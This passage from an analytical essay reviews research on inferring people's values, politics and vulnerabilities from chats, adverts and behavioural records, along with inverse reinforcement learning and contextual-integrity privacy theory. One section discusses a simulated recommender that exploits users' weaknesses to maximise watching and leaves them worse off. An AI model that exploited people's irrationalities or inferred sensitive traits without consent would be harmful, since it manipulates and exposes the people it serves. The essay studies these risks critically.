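| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
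| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Across all 19 values, kappa averages 0.25. The last row shows that "within one point" can be a misleading measure. Gemini was that close for three-quarters of the answers about independent thinking, yet its answers barely distinguished between participants. A system could get that result by assuming that everybody likes to form their own opinions. The questionnaire may be part of the problem, since participants' own answers to those three items were inconsistent. The correlation of 0.58 may also partly reflect values that most people share. Most people put caring for friends above power over others, so giving everyone a typical profile would already produce some agreement.

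The system tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power, a bias that Yun and colleagues suspect comes from the language model's training data. The participants were in their twenties and many were students, so the study is poorly suited to measuring how much harm this bias does. If Noreen is a traditional churchgoer, she is among the people whose values the system would be most likely to misjudge.

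Gemini also made errors on topics that participants hadn't discussed. One man rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6 in importance, but Gemini gave it a 2, although the subject had never come up in his chats. The "no data" answer that Koo and colleagues allowed their model would have been better here. Gemini sometimes read too much into a detail as well. It rated one participant low on wanting wealth, though he had rated himself 5, and part of its evidence was that he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch.

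The model could also make good use of indirect evidence. It matched another participant's answer on national security exactly, drawing on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

### Being convinced and being right

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that AI can *have* them. The first result measures how convincing the demonstration was, but it is little evidence of how accurate the inferences were, because a participant could be convinced by inaccurate inferences or unconvinced by accurate ones.

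For example, the man who cared about national security read Gemini's explanation that he did not really think about it and said, "Wait, this one is really true." Gemini had wrongly taken the topic's absence from the conversation as evidence of this, and he began to accept the error. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output. It could also have affected the participants who rated General User Model statements and lattice insights, since they too read the system's output before judging it.

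Some of the changes of mind were reasonable, however, because the questionnaire isn't always right when it disagrees with a prediction. In a blind comparison, 15 participants thought the chart of their questionnaire answers represented them better, and five preferred the chart inferred from their chats. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she might give stronger answers a second time.

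Yun and colleagues also ran a useful control for the Barnum effect. They had a language model answer questions in the participant's place, such as what the wealthy owe to society. Participants rated the answers without knowing what each was based on. Converted to a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), the averages were:

| What the answers were based on | Rating |
|---|---|
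| The participant's chats | 77 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73 |
| Randomly chosen values | 51 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35 |

The chats clearly helped, but a persona with random values still scored halfway up the scale, partly because its answers were pleasant and vague. Neither the General User Model study nor the latticing study showed people statements written about somebody else, so we don't know how many such statements people would have accepted as true of themselves.

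### Political leaning from non-political writing

Party allegiance is easier to check than a value in Schwartz's sense, because people usually know which party they support. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify Republicans and Democrats from what they wrote on other subjects. The researchers used data from Debate.org, a debating site where 3,511 users had stated their party, and from Reddit, where they chose about 2,000 people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

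GPT-4o labelled each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then labelled each user by majority vote among only that user's highest-confidence texts. They report F1 scores, which for two groups of similar size are usually close to the share of people correctly labelled. Guessing would score about 0.5. Using only non-political categories, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit.

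Much of this came from combining texts. A single non-political Reddit text (everything a user had written in one forum) gave a score of only 0.606. Scores were near 0.5 for the texts GPT-4o was least sure of and above 0.8 for those it was most sure of.

The label "non-political" is loose for some of the material, such as religion, which scored 0.742 on Debate.org, almost as high as politics itself at 0.750. Sports, music and fashion revealed less. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis after using another classifier to remove texts with explicit political content, and the findings still held. Some of the useful clues were cultural references that have acquired political associations, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

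The higher score on Reddit came from classifying active partisans whose own side approved of what they wrote. People with weak or mixed loyalties would be harder to classify.

On single texts, GPT-4o had only a small advantage over classifiers trained for the task. It scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, compared with 0.612 and 0.579 for the best trained classifier. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.619 and 0.534, so it did worse than that classifier on Reddit. Combining each user's texts widened GPT-4o's lead over most of the trained classifiers, but its score of 0.685 on Debate.org was still only about as good as the 71% that Bertrand and Kamenica's algorithm achieved from data on television viewing.

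### Political leaning from adverts

The adverts a person sees indirectly reflect what that person has done, because platforms choose adverts partly on the basis of past behaviour. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used about 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians, who had volunteered the data for research and answered questions about themselves. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each advert, drew conclusions from each browsing session, and then combined its notes on all of a person's sessions into a single profile. The process cost less than 0.5% of what human annotators would have cost.

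The model correctly picked party preference from five options for 41.6% of people. Chen and colleagues compare this with two methods based on national figures, which both do far worse. But their volunteers were not typical Australians. The Liberal–National Coalition was the most common choice nationally, yet only 28 of the 891 volunteers supported it, while 331 supported Labor and 315 the Greens. The third row of this table is therefore a fairer comparison.

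| Method | Party preference correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess the Coalition, the national favourite | 3.1% |
| Guess at random in the national proportions | 19.9% |
| Always guess Labor, the favourite in this sample | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with added information about Australia | 41.6% |

The best result beats a constant guess of Labor by about 4.5 percentage points, or 40 people out of 891. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because the model was not told that the sample leaned left and must have inferred some of this from the adverts. On an F1 score that weights all five options equally, it got 25.8%, compared with about 11% for always guessing Labor. Still, this is weak evidence about any one person's politics. The adverts revealed more about gender, which the model guessed correctly 76% of the time, compared with 64% for always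 guessing "male".

The models in these studies are now old (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024), and newer ones may well extract more from the same records. But they may not improve on every trait. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same 100 browsing sessions, and also showed the adverts to six people. On gender, GPT-4o was right 60% of the time and the newer GPT-5 76%, close to the human average of 74%. On party preference, GPT-4o scored 26%, GPT-5 25% and the human annotators 25%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 32% and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro 31%. With only 100 sessions, each model's score could be off by about nine points, but there is no sign of progress on party preference, perhaps because the adverts in a single session contain too little information for any model to infer it.

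## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

Longer records and newer models may reduce some of these errors. But even if a system had a record of Noreen's behaviour complete enough to predict everything she does, it could not infer her values from that record alone. The standard method for inferring goals from actions shows why.

### Working back from actions to goals

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and a program learns to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions and looks for the reward, or goal, that would explain them.

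This requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is that people tend to choose what is best by their own lights but make random mistakes. Let $W_g(a)$ be what action *a* is worth to a person with goal *g*, counting its later consequences. The chance that she takes the action is then

$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{e^{\beta W_g(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta W_g(b)}},$$

where the sum covers every action open to her. The number β describes how closely her choices follow her goal. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably.

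Bayes' rule turns a series of observed actions into a probability for each candidate goal:

$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid g).$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability assigned to goal $g$ before seeing the record. Each recorded action then shifts probability towards the goals under which that action is more likely.

Suppose Noreen's phone shows that she bets on 80% of nights. With two options and β = 1, the formula gives

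$$W(\text{bet})-W(\text{not bet})=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39.$$

Betting appears to be worth 1.39 units more to her than not betting. Even a short record is fairly informative. If she bets on eight nights out of ten, that record is about 6.9 times as likely with a gap of 1.39 as with a gap of zero. An observer who initially thought the two gaps equally likely would now be 87% confident that she prefers to bet.

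The size of the unit is arbitrary. With β = 2, the same record implies a gap of only 0.69, but this ambiguity is harmless because betting still ranks higher.

### A second explanation of the same nights

Now suppose that the betting site has a pull on Noreen late at night that affects what she does but is no part of what she values. Call it temptation, and let it add 2 to the attraction of betting. Then

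$$W(\text{bet})-W(\text{not bet})+2=1.39,$$

so the gap in worth is -0.61. On this account Noreen values *not* betting, and without the temptation she would bet on only about 35% of nights.

Both accounts predict betting on 80% of nights, so they give any sequence of nights the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them therefore stay the same however many nights are recorded. The temptation strength of 2 is invented, but any value above 1.39 reverses the conclusion, and the nightly record does not determine its strength.

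Other behaviour can also be ambiguous. If Noreen installs a program on Sunday morning to block betting sites and removes it at midnight on Tuesday, most people would conclude that she is trying to stop betting, because they assume that her Sunday choice is closer to her values than her Tuesday one. Someone who assumed the opposite could conclude from the same record that she loves betting and sometimes feels guilty after church.

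### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, for any goals at all there would be some planner that turns them into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the goals and always produces the observed behaviour is enough.

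Noreen's log-odds of betting are β times the gap in worth, plus temptation. Every row of this table gives log-odds of 1.39, which means she bets on 80% of nights.

| Account of Noreen | β | Gap in worth | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes betting | 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| She would rather not bet, but gives in | 1 | -0.61 | 2 |
| She reliably does the opposite of what she wants | -1 | -1.39 | 0 |
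| Her values have no effect on what she does | 0 | Any number | 1.39 |

Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve some of the other known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. More environments don't necessarily help if the person is irrational, because an observer can always explain new behaviour by changing the assumptions about how the person plans instead of those about the person's goals.

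Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here, measuring an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. By this measure, some absurd accounts are among the simplest. Adding a line or two to a program that reproduces Noreen's behaviour gives an account on which her only goal is to do whatever she does. Reversing both her goals and her planner, as in the third row, also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

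They argue that a realistic account needs a longer program because it must specify how strong each bias is. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can affect how much people will then pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple rule for making them.

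Yet people judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example that would normally seem too obvious to state: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing.

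The theorem shows that an observer must make some assumption, but it doesn't rule out a weak one being useful. He can dismiss the possibility that Noreen always does the opposite of what she wants. Assuming that people are at least somewhat better than chance at getting what they want makes β positive, which rules out the last two rows of the table. This assumption doesn't help him choose between the first two rows, which are the ones a person who knew Noreen might argue about.

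Knowing how a person reaches her decisions might help show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and stays in. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and think, from his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what each variable stood for could read the code to find out which explanation was right, but a brain has no labelled variables.

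### Building in known weaknesses

One response is to build temptation and error into the model from the start. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and then more slowly. Suppose a delay of *d* days divides a reward's value by 1 + *d*. Then $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But a month ahead, $110 on day 31 (worth $3.44) beats $100 on day 30 (worth $3.23). The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but when day 30 arrives she prefers the $100.

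In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone walks through a small town looking for a place to eat. A naive planner takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop and she gives in to temptation when she gets close. A sophisticated planner knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route. Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases. Given three observations of one person, who ended up with doughnuts twice, it calculated a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A model that did not allow for giving in to temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the other occasion as a random mistake.

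A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, which seems reasonable given only three meals. When Evans and colleagues showed such routes to 120 people, the participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The program's inferences are therefore somewhat like people's. But this similarity doesn't show that the inferences are correct, since both may rest on the same assumption.

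The programmer must list the possible biases in advance, and the program will interpret any bias missing from the list as either a preference or a random mistake. He must also decide which point of view counts, because the program doesn't learn this. Evans and colleagues reasonably define a person's preferences as what she would choose if delay made no difference, which favours Noreen on Sunday over Noreen at midnight.

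In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a different weakness, which is that people plan only a few steps ahead. In one of their puzzles, a player who wants a blue gem uses up a key too early and can no longer reach the gem. Their program still infers that she wanted it, because the mistake is typical of someone who wanted the blue gem and didn't look far enough ahead. This works for people who fail through lack of foresight, but Noreen may foresee what will happen at midnight.

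### Using more deliberate behaviour

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that orders food by observing what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos and has compromised with himself by buying only small bags. The pantry records that he finishes every bag, so it orders bigger ones, and more of them, which leaves him worse off even though its predictions of what he will eat are excellent.

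They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert the time an echo takes to return into a distance. Similarly, they argue, a designer needs psychology to infer what people want from what they do, and more data alone won't help.

Their most practical suggestion is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. A click may be almost a reflex, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more thought. If the quick and slow behaviours suggest different preferences, the designer should suspect that clicks are misleading. They cite an audit of Facebook's feed, which ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and the reverse for Black users. When the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts equally. The bias did not appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people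 consider more carefully.

A platform could also survey a small sample of users, learn how their behaviour relates to what they say they want, and apply the result to everyone else. This assumes that the relationship stays the same and that users who are alike in other ways are also alike in this one. Even the most deliberate recorded behaviour may carry some bias, so the designer needs a formula for how bias declines as people think harder. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that psychology mostly lacks such formulas and that they know of no formal method for combining them with machine learning. They point out that a partial correction can still be useful. Search engines, for example, allow for people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top.

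A considered preference differs from a revealed one in more than deliberation. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, also require enough self-control, information and options. Noreen's temptation concerns only her self-control, but she might also bet because nothing else is open at midnight. The record would then reflect her town as much as it reflects her. Lazar and colleagues add that some values leave hardly any trace in behaviour. For example, no single click expresses a person's wish for public debate to serve democracy.

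### Inferring values from other values

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, starts from that last difficulty. He has never had occasion to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can guess it from his interest in staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that machines reason in the same way. People want many things only as a means to others, so a system that knows some of a person's values and beliefs can work out more. In a simple case where an outcome *o* affects only one other outcome *x*, his formula for its value reduces to

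$$V(o)=r(o)+\big[P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid\text{not }o)\big]\big[V(x)-V(\text{not }x)\big],$$

where $r(o)$ is what *o* is worth for its own sake, and the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 units to someone who believes that a vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 70% to 90%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she believes that she is immune, it is worth nothing.

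The method needs correct values to start from, and any mistake in them carries through to its inferences. If a system assumes that Noreen likes betting, it will infer that she wants a faster betting app and a higher spending limit. If it assumes that she would rather not bet, it will infer that she wants a blocker. The reasoning is equally good in both cases. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, which prior information about a person's beliefs and values can help to solve.

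He also leaves open what a system should do about values that depend on false beliefs. His example is a smoker who would stop if he knew what smoking does to his health.

### Adding what people say

A third possible explanation for Noreen's betting is that she wrongly believes she will win. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, tested for both false beliefs and lack of self-control among frequent sports bettors. The study had 444 participants, according to a policy brief from Stanford IFDM (2026), a research initiative on financial decisions. According to the study's registration, *An Experimental Investigation of Mobile Sports Betting Consumption*, participants linked their betting accounts, which gave the researchers up to twelve months of past bets as well as new ones. In surveys 31 days apart, participants also said how much they expected to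 win and to bet.

The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar staked. Brown and colleagues also found significant self-control problems, though these were smaller than the overoptimism. Account records alone would have shown the losses but not that participants had expected to break even. Combining the records with participants' answers gives a reason to divide the attraction of betting into enjoyment, error and temptation, which more betting records could not have provided.

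This approach assumes that people answer honestly and know what they think. It also assumes that when people's answers conflict with their behaviour, the answers should carry some weight. A bettor who says he wants to cut down may be reporting a value or giving the answer he thinks a researcher would approve of.

### Where engagement and stated wishes diverge

Temptation and false belief would matter little if people's clicks usually matched what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether the two match on Twitter. The platform ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown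 each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

| The ranking's tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | -0.18 |
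| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the user's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of political opponents after reading | -0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. By that measure, users preferred it. When asked, they said they preferred it very slightly overall but disliked its choice of political tweets. The gap between what users did and what they said is small and mostly concerns politics, so it doesn't show that clicks are worthless as a guide to what people want. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

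Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said about them, and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less abuse of the user's own side, while abuse of the other side stayed about the same. Some people, it seems, want to be spared only the hostility that is aimed at them. Whether they would still want this with better information and more time to reflect is another question, and a quick survey answer can't settle it. (The choice was also limited, since the ranking itself had picked about half of the tweets.)

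*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in values directly among 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. A language model labelled posts with Schwartz's 19 values, and the researchers compared the results with each person's own account of their values. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured had a correlation of -0.15 with people's own. This correlation was -0.23 for Democrats and -0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

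Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible for the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (-0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but rests on little data, since 961 engagements from 149 people would include only about 65 replies. The researchers also did not test whether replies cause the mismatch.

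If they are right, some of the trouble comes from treating all engagement as approval. A system can learn a good deal about what a person values from the accounts they follow, but a reply to a post may reveal nothing, or the reverse of what the system assumes. Engagement can mislead even when people aren't giving in to temptation. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which some people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made their search harder.

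### Is it worse to learn people's weaknesses than their values?

Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system is more dangerous if it knows a person's irrationalities than if it knows her values. A system that knows only her values has to offer her something she wants in order to influence her, while one that knows only her irrationalities can influence her only by exploiting them.

They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it chooses one of 1,000 videos, and its aim is for the user to watch to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, for instance in genre and storyline. Another five describe tricks, such as cliffhangers, and how susceptible the user is to them. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, then

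$$P(\text{watch})=e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2},\qquad \text{benefit to user if she watches}=10-100\,\Delta_R^2.$$

A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of videos but left them worse off, with an average benefit of about -2.4 a day, where not watching counts as zero. One that always picked the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but the average benefit was about +3.

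The formulas make it possible to check where the harm comes from. A 77% chance of watching means that the two squared distances sum to about 0.26. Both distances affect watching in exactly the same way, so each squared distance should be about 0.13. A finished video is then worth 10 - 13, or about -3, and multiplying this by the 77% chance of watching gives roughly the -2.4 that Gorman and Armstrong report.

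The harm therefore depends heavily on the 10, which is how much better a perfectly suitable video is than whatever else the user might have done. If it were 30, the same arithmetic would give about 13 a day for the recommender that maximises watching and 12 for the one that picks the user's favourite. The supposedly exploitative system would be slightly better for its users, because they would watch more videos and nearly all would be worth watching.

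The system's knowledge matters less than the paper's conclusion suggests. Gorman and Armstrong also simulated recommenders that began with knowledge of only the preferences, only the weaknesses, or neither. As they argue, the one that knew the weaknesses did the most harm at first, and the one that knew the preferences did the least. But they all kept learning from what users watched and moved towards the same -2.4. The recommender that benefited its users had a different aim. Its knowledge of their preferences does not by itself explain the benefit, because the recommender that knew everything had that knowledge too and harmed its users.

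A system can also exploit a weakness without identifying it. A betting company that sends Noreen offers at whatever hour produces the most bets will end up sending them around midnight, because it only has to predict her behaviour and doesn't need to estimate her temptation.

The argument raises a difficulty for Evans and colleagues' approach. Their kind of program has to estimate how strongly Noreen is tempted, and when, before it can conclude that she would rather not bet. Her bank could use that estimate to block payments to betting sites at midnight, if she wanted it to, but a betting company could use it to time its offers more precisely. Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn people's values directly instead of first learning their biases and then deducing their values from behaviour. In Noreen's case that would mostly mean asking her, although they warn that people often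 don't say what they really want.

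## How inferred values affect privacy

Noreen can refuse to answer a survey question about whether she gambles, but she can't refuse to have the answer inferred from her records, because she usually doesn't know about the inference. She may not know about it even when she has agreed to share every record it uses.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party says that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer, although neither man said so.

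Noreen's records can combine in the same way. Suppose her town has 10,000 adults. On Tuesday evenings, 100 phones stop at the church hall. Ten belong to members of the gambling support group and 90 to members of a choir. All ten people in the support group still open betting sites late at night, and so do 5% of everyone else.

| What an observer knows about a phone | Chance that its owner is in the support group |
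|---|---|
| It stops at the hall on Tuesdays | 10% (10 of 100) |
| It opens betting sites late at night | 2% (10 of about 510) |
| Both | 69% (10 of about 14.5) |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Noreen could share her location with a weather app and her browsing with an advertiser, understand exactly what each record shows, and still not realise that someone who bought both could probably identify her as a problem gambler.

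A longer privacy notice would not help much. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, points out that consent assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, add that companies often think of new uses for data after collecting it, so no notice could have described those uses. Even when a company knows how it will use the data, a notice simple enough to understand will leave out details that matter.

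### Contextual integrity

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on how information moves, not on whether the information is private in itself. A norm about information specifies who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, for instance, or for sale). If any of these changes, the norm may no longer permit the transfer. Shoppers can see what is in each other's trolleys, but under this theory, ten people each glancing at someone's trolley on a different occasion is different from one company recording its contents every time.

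| | Her grocery order | An inference from it | Her phone's location | An inference from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Noreen | Noreen | Noreen | Noreen |
| Sender | Noreen | Supermarket | Her phone | Data broker |
| Recipient | Supermarket | Advertiser | Weather app | Betting company |
| Type of information | What to deliver | Whether she cares about animals | Where she is | Whether she attends a group for gamblers |
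| Terms of transfer | To fill the order | For sale | To provide a forecast | For sale |

In both examples, everything except the subject has changed. Even if the supermarket sold no data and only inferred that Noreen cares about animals, the type of information would still be new. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that holding data legitimately entitles them to whatever they can calculate from it. She remarks that nobody would defend a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that its ingredients are harmless. If people accept that Facebook may know their sexual orientation only when they choose to post it, they have not agreed to let Facebook deduce it from their list of friends.

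Breaking a norm creates only a presumption against the transfer. Under the theory, whether the transfer is justified then depends on whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it helps or hinders the purpose of the setting. For example, patients who fear that their information will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, members of the gambling group may stop coming if they learn that betting companies can identify them. The case against selling the grocery inference is weaker because people will go on buying lentils, so the objection has to rest on Noreen's interests or on fairness.

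The theory is hardest to apply to raw signals, which Nissenbaum calls data primitives. People have norms about who may know that someone attends a support group, but none about who may know a pair of map coordinates, which mean nothing to them until someone matches the coordinates to a building. A company has already collected the coordinates by the time they mean enough to Noreen for her to object.

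Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, worries that if courts adopted the theory, judges would have to decide which older setting a new technology resembles, and companies with good lawyers could argue for whichever comparison suited them. He predicts that these companies would usually win, though he doesn't argue that any rival theory would do better.

Norms can also adapt to bad practices. Nissenbaum's contextual integrity includes a presumption in favour of established norms, so a supermarket that had profiled its customers long enough for the practice to become normal would be in a better position than one that had just started. The second stage of her framework can still condemn an established norm, so *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) goes too far when it argues that contextual integrity can't object to a harmful practice once it has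 become normal.

Gajavalli and colleagues prefer to define privacy as protection from harm caused by the use of personal data. They asked 400 students about systems that infer personal characteristics to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. When the characteristics were demographic facts or personality traits, the students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less likely to call the information inherently private. People probably see many values the same way. Noreen might tell anyone who asks that she is a Christian and still object if an employer sorted applicants by religion.

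### Learning about Noreen from other people

Companies can also learn about Noreen from people who did agree to share. Barocas and Nissenbaum's example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had told it by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for what was distinctive about these women's purchases, then searched everyone else's records for the same pattern. (In a famous story, a father discovered that his teenage daughter was pregnant because Target sent her coupons for baby products. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that the story may be apocryphal and that, if it did happen, it was most likely a coincidence.)

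Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way the few who disclose something determine what a company can infer about everybody. The same is true of values, because anyone with access to other Americans' browsing records could apply the rules that Kalimeri and colleagues learned from their volunteers. The modest accuracy they reported is an estimate of how well such a rule works on strangers, although people who would refuse to take part may be harder to predict than volunteers.

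If Noreen refused to fill in the questionnaire, the rule would barely change, because it would still be based on thousands of other people's answers. Withholding her behavioural records would protect her better, but not completely, because gaps in a record can also be informative. For example, not using certain websites and apps marked people as traditional.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff thinks this threat differs from the two that data protection has traditionally dealt with: intrusion, in which someone gets hold of a confidential record, and re-identification, in which someone works out whom an anonymous record describes. In the 1990s, for example, Massachusetts released hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their dependants without their names, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor's medical record in it. A prediction requires neither, because someone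 could predict that Noreen goes to a gambling group even if nobody had ever recorded it. There may therefore be no such record to secure or make anonymous.

Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, says that a person's privacy is violated when someone predicts personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Making the training data anonymous doesn't prevent this, because the rule learned from the data works without names. Differential privacy doesn't prevent it either. Gajavalli and colleagues note that it protects the people whose data trained a model but not the people the model is later used on. Mühlhoff concludes that privacy can't be left to individual choice, since each person's choice affects what companies can predict about others.

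His definition is so broad that a film service would seem to violate a viewer's predictive privacy if it guessed her tastes without telling her and then showed her different films than it showed her neighbour. We would still need something like Nissenbaum's questions about interests and purposes to distinguish this from a lender's guess about her gambling.

### How ChatGPT users reacted

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked people about inferences from their own conversations. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool based on the General User Model. Each then rated twelve of its inferences on five-point scales. Participants chose six that stood out to them, and the tool added six that it had scored as especially sensitive. (One participant rated only eleven, so the total was 215.)

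Participants rated their comfort with the inferences at about 4 out of 5 on average. Afterwards, they rated themselves much more interested (4.33) than upset (1.67). But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Low on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
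| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected the system to be able to infer this from what she had typed, though she didn't dispute the inference or regret typing anything. Fifteen participants raised concerns of this kind, which suggests that even experienced users know what they have disclosed much better than what can be inferred from it.

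Participants did not find every accurate inference acceptable. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but judged 23 of those to be of little use to the system, a combination Monteiro and colleagues call an overstep. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt that an inference about gender identity, drawn from a conversation about legal records, was "a little bit of a violation".

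Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third-party tools that act on the user's behalf. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy averaged 3.56 for the platform. Participants were less comfortable with inferences about relationships than with inferences about interests (3.11 against 4.17 for use by the platform).

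Contextual integrity predicts that a change of recipient will matter, and these results fit that prediction. However, each question changed the purpose as well as the recipient. The platform would use the inference to improve conversations, and the advertisers would use it to target adverts, so the study can't separate the effect of recipient from the effect of purpose. About half the participants also found a third-party tool too abstract to distinguish from an advertiser.

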